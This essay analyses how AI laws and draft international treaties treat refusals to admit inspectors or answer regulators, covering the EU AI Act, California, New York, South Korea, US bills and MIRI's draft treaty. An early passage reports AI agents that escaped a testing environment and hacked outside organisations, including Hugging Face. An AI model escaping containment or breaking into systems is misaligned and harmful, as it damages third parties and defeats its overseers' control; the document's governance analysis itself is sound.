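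The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, and in the new rules on AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request. Article 91 does not distinguish between simple and mandatory requests, and under it the provider "shall supply the information requested". According to Euractiv, the Commission is more lenient in practice. It follows an unanswered request with a second one, and the company risks a fine only after that. If so, refusing the first request gains the company only a little time.

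The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic became public in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. None of this coverage mentions a company that refused to answer, a demand for access to a model, or a fine.

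Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) also found legal experts questioning how far the EU's powers extend when a model escapes from a test. A company could therefore refuse access because it believes the Commission has no right to ask. If the company were right, its refusal would not be a breach and would be only weak evidence that it was hiding something. If it were wrong, it could face the full 3% fine, so it would be safer to answer and dispute the Commission's powers in court.

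### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure more than inspection. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law gives officials no right to enter a data centre or test a model, so a developer has little to refuse except publishing or reporting.

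SB 53 sets the same maximum fine for failing to publish the plan as for failing to follow it. Article 101 also sets equal maximums, but SB 53's is so low that large companies would hardly notice it. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, $1 million is 0.002%. The attorney general can also use general powers to subpoena documents, and a court can punish a company for contempt if it defies an order to comply, which is probably a more serious threat than the fine.

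New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to show the attorney general their safety protocols on request, with almost nothing blacked out, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor's agreement with the legislature moved the law closer to California's and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It also provided for an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

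South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, goes further than either state on access, but as passed it sets no fine for turning inspectors away. The science ministry can demand materials from a company it suspects of certain violations and can send officials to inspect its premises. The fines, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), are for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a local representative, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. The ministry can issue such an order only after it has found a violation, so a company that keeps inspectors out may also avoid an order it could be fined for disobeying. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

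### The bills in the US Congress

None of the three main federal proposals is law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Bill, not law | Requires approval before release |
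| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, not law | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, not law | Sets no binding federal safety standards |

Under the MONITOR Act's approach, the government may not need to punish a refusal. If a developer needs approval to release a model, and the regulator won't approve a model it hasn't tested, then a developer that refuses testing can't release its model. The regulator doesn't have to infer anything from the refusal. But a rule about release gives the government no leverage over a developer that is content to use the model only internally.

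Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would already be on site, so a company could refuse them only by cutting off their access or sending them home, and the government would know at once. This would make a refusal easier to prove and probably more suspicious, because the company would be withdrawing access it had already given safely.

A power to block dangerous models is less useful when a developer won't allow tests, because the government may be unable to show that the model is dangerous. The bills could avoid this problem by letting the regulator block any model it has asked to evaluate but been unable to.

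## What would draft AI treaties do with a refusal?

A state that turned inspectors away today would probably break no international AI agreement, because none in force seems to require states to admit them. Under the most detailed draft treaty, refusal would be a breach, and the state could lose its chips. But if another state wanted to justify sabotage or a military strike, the refusal would count only as evidence. In one version of that draft, the United States or China could also block an inspection on its own territory before inspectors arrived.

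### No right of entry yet

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written the first binding treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention commits members to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026, but signing alone doesn't bind a state to the whole treaty. According to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention enters into force only after five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, but this doesn't count towards the three because the EU is not a member state. The convention does not appear to have entered into force by early December.

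Even in force, the convention would give nobody the right to enter state A's data centre. Its members report to a conference of the parties, set up domestic oversight bodies, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it might not apply to a secret training run.

Governments have started to discuss stronger measures. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States and China are also due to hold official talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced these talks as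 a formal result of the May 2026 summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. Neither the leaders' call nor the planned talks create a duty to admit inspectors.

For now, other states can use A's refusal only as evidence of a violation, and only in limited circumstances. A court could consider it only if A had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The refusal would also have to be evidence of something unlawful, and no treaty in force bans the training run. If someone had used the data centre to attack hospitals in another country, however, that country could argue, as Britain did over the mines, that A must have known, and A's silence might count against it.

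### Two versions of one draft

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, have drafted a much stricter treaty in two versions. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is in the November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues, the source of the 10²⁴ limit in the state A example. The book version's drafters call it illustrative and admit they are not well versed in international law, so they would presumably expect lawyers to fill some of its gaps.

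Both versions aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations. States must report any run above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility.

State A's thousand chips are about sixty times that last limit. At the speed assumed earlier, they would pass 10²² operations in seven hours and 10²³ in under three days. This weakens A's excuse that the company only runs an existing model for its customers. If the company spent three days of the six weeks retraining that model, it broke the ban, and three days of training are much easier to hide among ordinary customer traffic than 29 days.

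### Twenty-four hours to open the gate

Under Article X of both versions, the treaty's council can call a challenge inspection if it has credible information about dangerous AI activities. The state must then grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

Neither version expressly calls a refusal a violation, but a state that keeps inspectors out breaks both the access clause, which uses the word "must", and Article I, which obliges every party to carry out the treaty's verification arrangements. A's lawyers could argue that the drafters left refusals out on purpose, since both versions do use the word "violation" for mistreating whistleblowers and for revealing their identities without authorisation. This argument is weak because the two provisions are binding whether or not the treaty calls a breach of them a violation.

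A has better ways to keep inspectors out without breaking the treaty. Each member of the inspection team needs A's approval, so A could reject one after another. The drafters try to prevent this by having the treaty's technical staff maintain lists of inspectors approved in advance. A could also lawfully refuse any challenge inspection after the twentieth in a year, unless the council had raised the limit.

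Inspectors must take "absolute care" to protect sensitive information and may pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. But unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, Article X has no rules on what a state may cover up or what it must offer instead. A company that hung a sheet over one rack of servers to protect a hospital's data would not know whether this counted as refusing an inspection.

### Penalties for any violation

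Article XI applies once the council determines that a state has violated the treaty. The council can then impose more monitoring or restrictions on AI activities, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include the use of force.

These penalties are available for any violation, so the council could punish a refusal as heavily as a banned training run. Violators would have no advantage in refusing if they could be sure of that punishment, but the council may also do nothing. Some of the penalties also make little sense for this offence. More monitoring is a weak threat to a state that has just refused monitoring, and collecting the hardware would require the access that the state has refused.

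A could face separate charges for the refusal and the banned run. The draft sets no standard of proof, and the council would have to judge the evidence itself. Scher and colleagues mention in their notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but the draft's Article XI contains no such clause.

### What would justify a strike?

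Protective Actions can include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Under Article XII, a state may take them if there is "credible evidence" that someone is carrying out or about to carry out activities aimed at superintelligence in violation of Article I or Articles IV to VIII. Neither version includes Article X among these articles.

The omission protects a refusing state less than it seems to, because the list includes Article I, which covers all of the treaty's verification arrangements, and Article VII, which requires continuous checks at declared data centres. A's better defence is that Article XII applies only to activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence. A could argue that refusing inspectors is not such an activity and can only be evidence of what is going on inside the facility.

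Article II makes one part of the case easier to prove. If someone develops AI without authorisation and beyond the training limits, the treaty treats the aim as superintelligence, even if the developer only wanted a better customer-service model. The wording gives the accused no chance to disprove this, so the rule is closer to a deemed breach than to a rebuttable presumption. But it covers only the purpose of a training run, and the accuser still needs evidence that the run took place.

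The draft does not define "credible evidence". The phrase sounds much weaker than clear and convincing proof, and it is close to the "credible information" that justifies an inspection. A suspicious government may therefore think it has most of what it needs for a strike before the inspectors arrive, and that a refusal supplies the rest. In the invented example of 1,000 data centres, a refusal raised the chance of a banned run from 10% to 25%. If 25% counted as credible evidence, three out of four strikes made on that basis would hit innocent operators.

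Article XII contains some protection against this. An action has to be necessary and proportionate, and a state should use force only as a last resort, normally after sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. But a state can skip these steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", and the same article justifies acting early on the grounds that superintelligence could arrive fast. A government that feared a secret training run would probably consider every refusal time-sensitive.

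Nobody has to approve a strike in advance. The council reviews it afterwards and can treat an unjustified one as a violation, but the listed penalties don't include compensation for the state that was hit. The draft bases these rules on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Many international lawyers reject force against a threat that is not yet imminent, and a state's obligations under the Charter override any conflicting treaty.

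In the notes to their paper, Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 as a precedent for Protective Actions. That bombing followed Iraq's failure to cooperate with UN inspectors, but Article XII on its face does not allow force in response to obstruction. A government that wanted to strike a state for refusing inspectors could cite the drafters' example as justification.

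### Losing permission instead

Two other articles attach a consequence to missing information without treating it as a violation. The first is Article IV, which covers training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The state has to report such a run beforehand and give inspectors supervised access to the data. If the state doesn't give them enough access, the inspectors may refuse permission for the run. A company that wants to keep its data secret can choose not to train the model.

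In the book version, a run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend the deadline. An overworked office could therefore let a run through by accident. In the paper, a run can't go ahead until American and Chinese inspectors at the training site have both approved it in writing.

Article VII covers chips that are already running. If the available methods can't give enough assurance that nobody is using them for banned work, the owner has to switch them off, and inspectors or some other approved method must confirm that they stay off. The owner can therefore lose the use of the chips just because verification fails. The order is easy to check, because an electricity meter shows whether state A's chips are on. Scher and colleagues give a figure of 700 watts for each H100, so a thousand would draw 0.7 megawatts. If A ignored the order, its electricity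 records would prove that it had disobeyed, even though they could not prove a training run.

### A week at state A's data centre

Suppose state A has joined the book version of the treaty and declared the data centre. Article VII then entitles inspectors to continuous access, so A breaks it by shutting them out. If the council votes on Monday for a challenge inspection and the gate is still locked when the 24 hours run out on Tuesday, A has also broken Article X.

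Another government now raises a formal concern. A has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, so it has until Sunday. A replies that the company is protecting trade secrets. By then the chips could have done 2 × 10²³ operations since the vote, which is a fifth of the limit for a new model and twice the limit for retraining an old one. The company could also have deleted its logs, because Articles X and XI don't require A to preserve anything.

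The agency would do better to order the chips turned off on Tuesday under Article VII. It could do so without waiting for A's explanation or a finding of guilt, and the order would prevent further training if A obeyed.

The following Monday, the council could find by majority vote that A had refused access, and call for sanctions. It would have more trouble finding that A had carried out a banned run, because its only evidence is busy chips and a locked gate. But a hostile neighbour wouldn't have to wait for either vote. It could announce that it has credible evidence, call the situation time-sensitive and disable the building that night. If inspectors later found only customer queries on the surviving disks, the neighbour would have destroyed a lawful business.

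A might instead try to leave the treaty. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which A would have to cooperate with inspectors and remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. In both versions, a departing state acknowledges that its cooperation helps others avoid using Protective Actions. This acknowledgment is the closest thing in the draft to a warning that a state's refusal will count as evidence against it.

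### When the suspect has a veto

The two versions differ most in who decides. In the book version, the council has 15 members, ten of them elected. The other five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which have no veto here. Eight votes are enough to order an inspection. If the suspected state is on the council, it may vote, which the Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow, but it would need seven allies to defeat the request. Six members could also prevent a vote by staying away, because the council needs ten present to act.

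In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Suppose China requests a challenge inspection of a suspicious data centre in Texas, and the United States votes against it. The council then can't call the inspection, so the 24-hour period never starts. The United States has avoided the inspection without refusing one or breaching Article X.

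The same veto weakens the other remedies. The council probably can't find a violation unless both members agree, so the United States would have to vote against itself before it faced the penalties in Article XI. Each member can also veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff, including any order to switch off American chips. The paper lets the council install remote switches to disable chips when it can't verify compliance, but using them would seem to require the same consensus. The notes suggest switches that each side could use alone against the other's data centres, but the draft leaves them out.

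China could still act under Article XII, which doesn't require a vote. The paper therefore lets each of the two countries that matter most block the inspection and the milder penalties, but leaves the other free to decide by itself whether the evidence justifies sabotage or force.

Other states can benefit from the veto too. If state A were a close ally of China, China could block an inspection there. The council can admit more members, but under the consensus rule each new member would also have a veto.

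There are good reasons to give the two countries this much power. Neither is likely to sign a treaty that lets a majority of other states send inspectors into its military data centres, and a treaty that lacked either country would not stop the race. Scher and colleagues also expect each to rely mainly on its own intelligence services. Article X requires the technical staff to give both governments everything they learn, unfiltered. Routine checks at declared sites don't need a council vote, so the veto does the most harm when someone suspects a hidden site.

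But that is what challenge inspections are for, and the paper calls them a "critical function". The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia show that a treaty can rely on consensus without requiring it for every inspection. As Wasil and colleagues note, a joint commission of the two countries oversaw the treaties and decided by consensus. But under New START each side could carry out its yearly quota of inspections without asking the commission, so the United States could call it a breach when Russia stopped admitting inspectors. An AI treaty could likewise give each country the right to some of the 20 yearly inspections.

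A country whose inspection request is vetoed can still use satellites, intercepted communications and informers, which Wasil and colleagues distinguish from methods that need the suspected state's approval. Both versions of the draft forbid states from interfering with satellites or deliberately hiding things from them. A veto could also be evidence of a violation, but probably weak evidence, because a great power would be tempted to veto any foreign inspection of a sensitive site.

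### Other proposals

The idea of a firm duty to admit inspectors is recent, as an earlier draft shows. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposed a ban above 10²⁴ operations. States would report where their large concentrations of chips were, and would negotiate in good faith about a protocol for outside investigators and an agency to enforce the treaty. Until they agreed on the protocol, A could turn investigators away without breaking the treaty. It would be in breach only if it failed to negotiate in good faith.

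Miotti's draft has one stronger provision, which would require states to report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council. Refusing inspectors could add to that suspicion. Other disputes would go to negotiation or any other peaceful means the parties chose, so State A could avoid court by not agreeing to it.

| Text | Duty to admit inspectors | Who can order a challenge inspection | Stated consequence of refusing |
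|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | None | Nobody | None |
| Miotti, 2023 | A promise to negotiate a protocol | Nobody yet | None |
| Book version, 2025 | Within 24 hours | A majority of 15 members | None specific to refusal, but the council can penalise any violation |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Within 24 hours | The United States and China together | The same, if both agree |

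More recent proposals concentrate on how to verify compliance. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), who come from China, the United States and elsewhere, aim to turn broad goals into checkable claims and discuss verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Refusal would probably look different under each. A state could turn away an inspector, withhold a proof or disconnect a monitoring device, and a treaty that mentioned only access to sites might not cover the last two.

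AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access and could read internal messages and work logs. Most refusals would then be partial. A company might leave one chat channel out of the inspectors' feed, or hold a meeting in a room they couldn't enter. It might have a good reason, such as keeping a conversation with its lawyers private, or it might be planning a banned run. The 24-hour deadline in Article X would help little, because the inspectors would already be in the building and might not know the channel existed.
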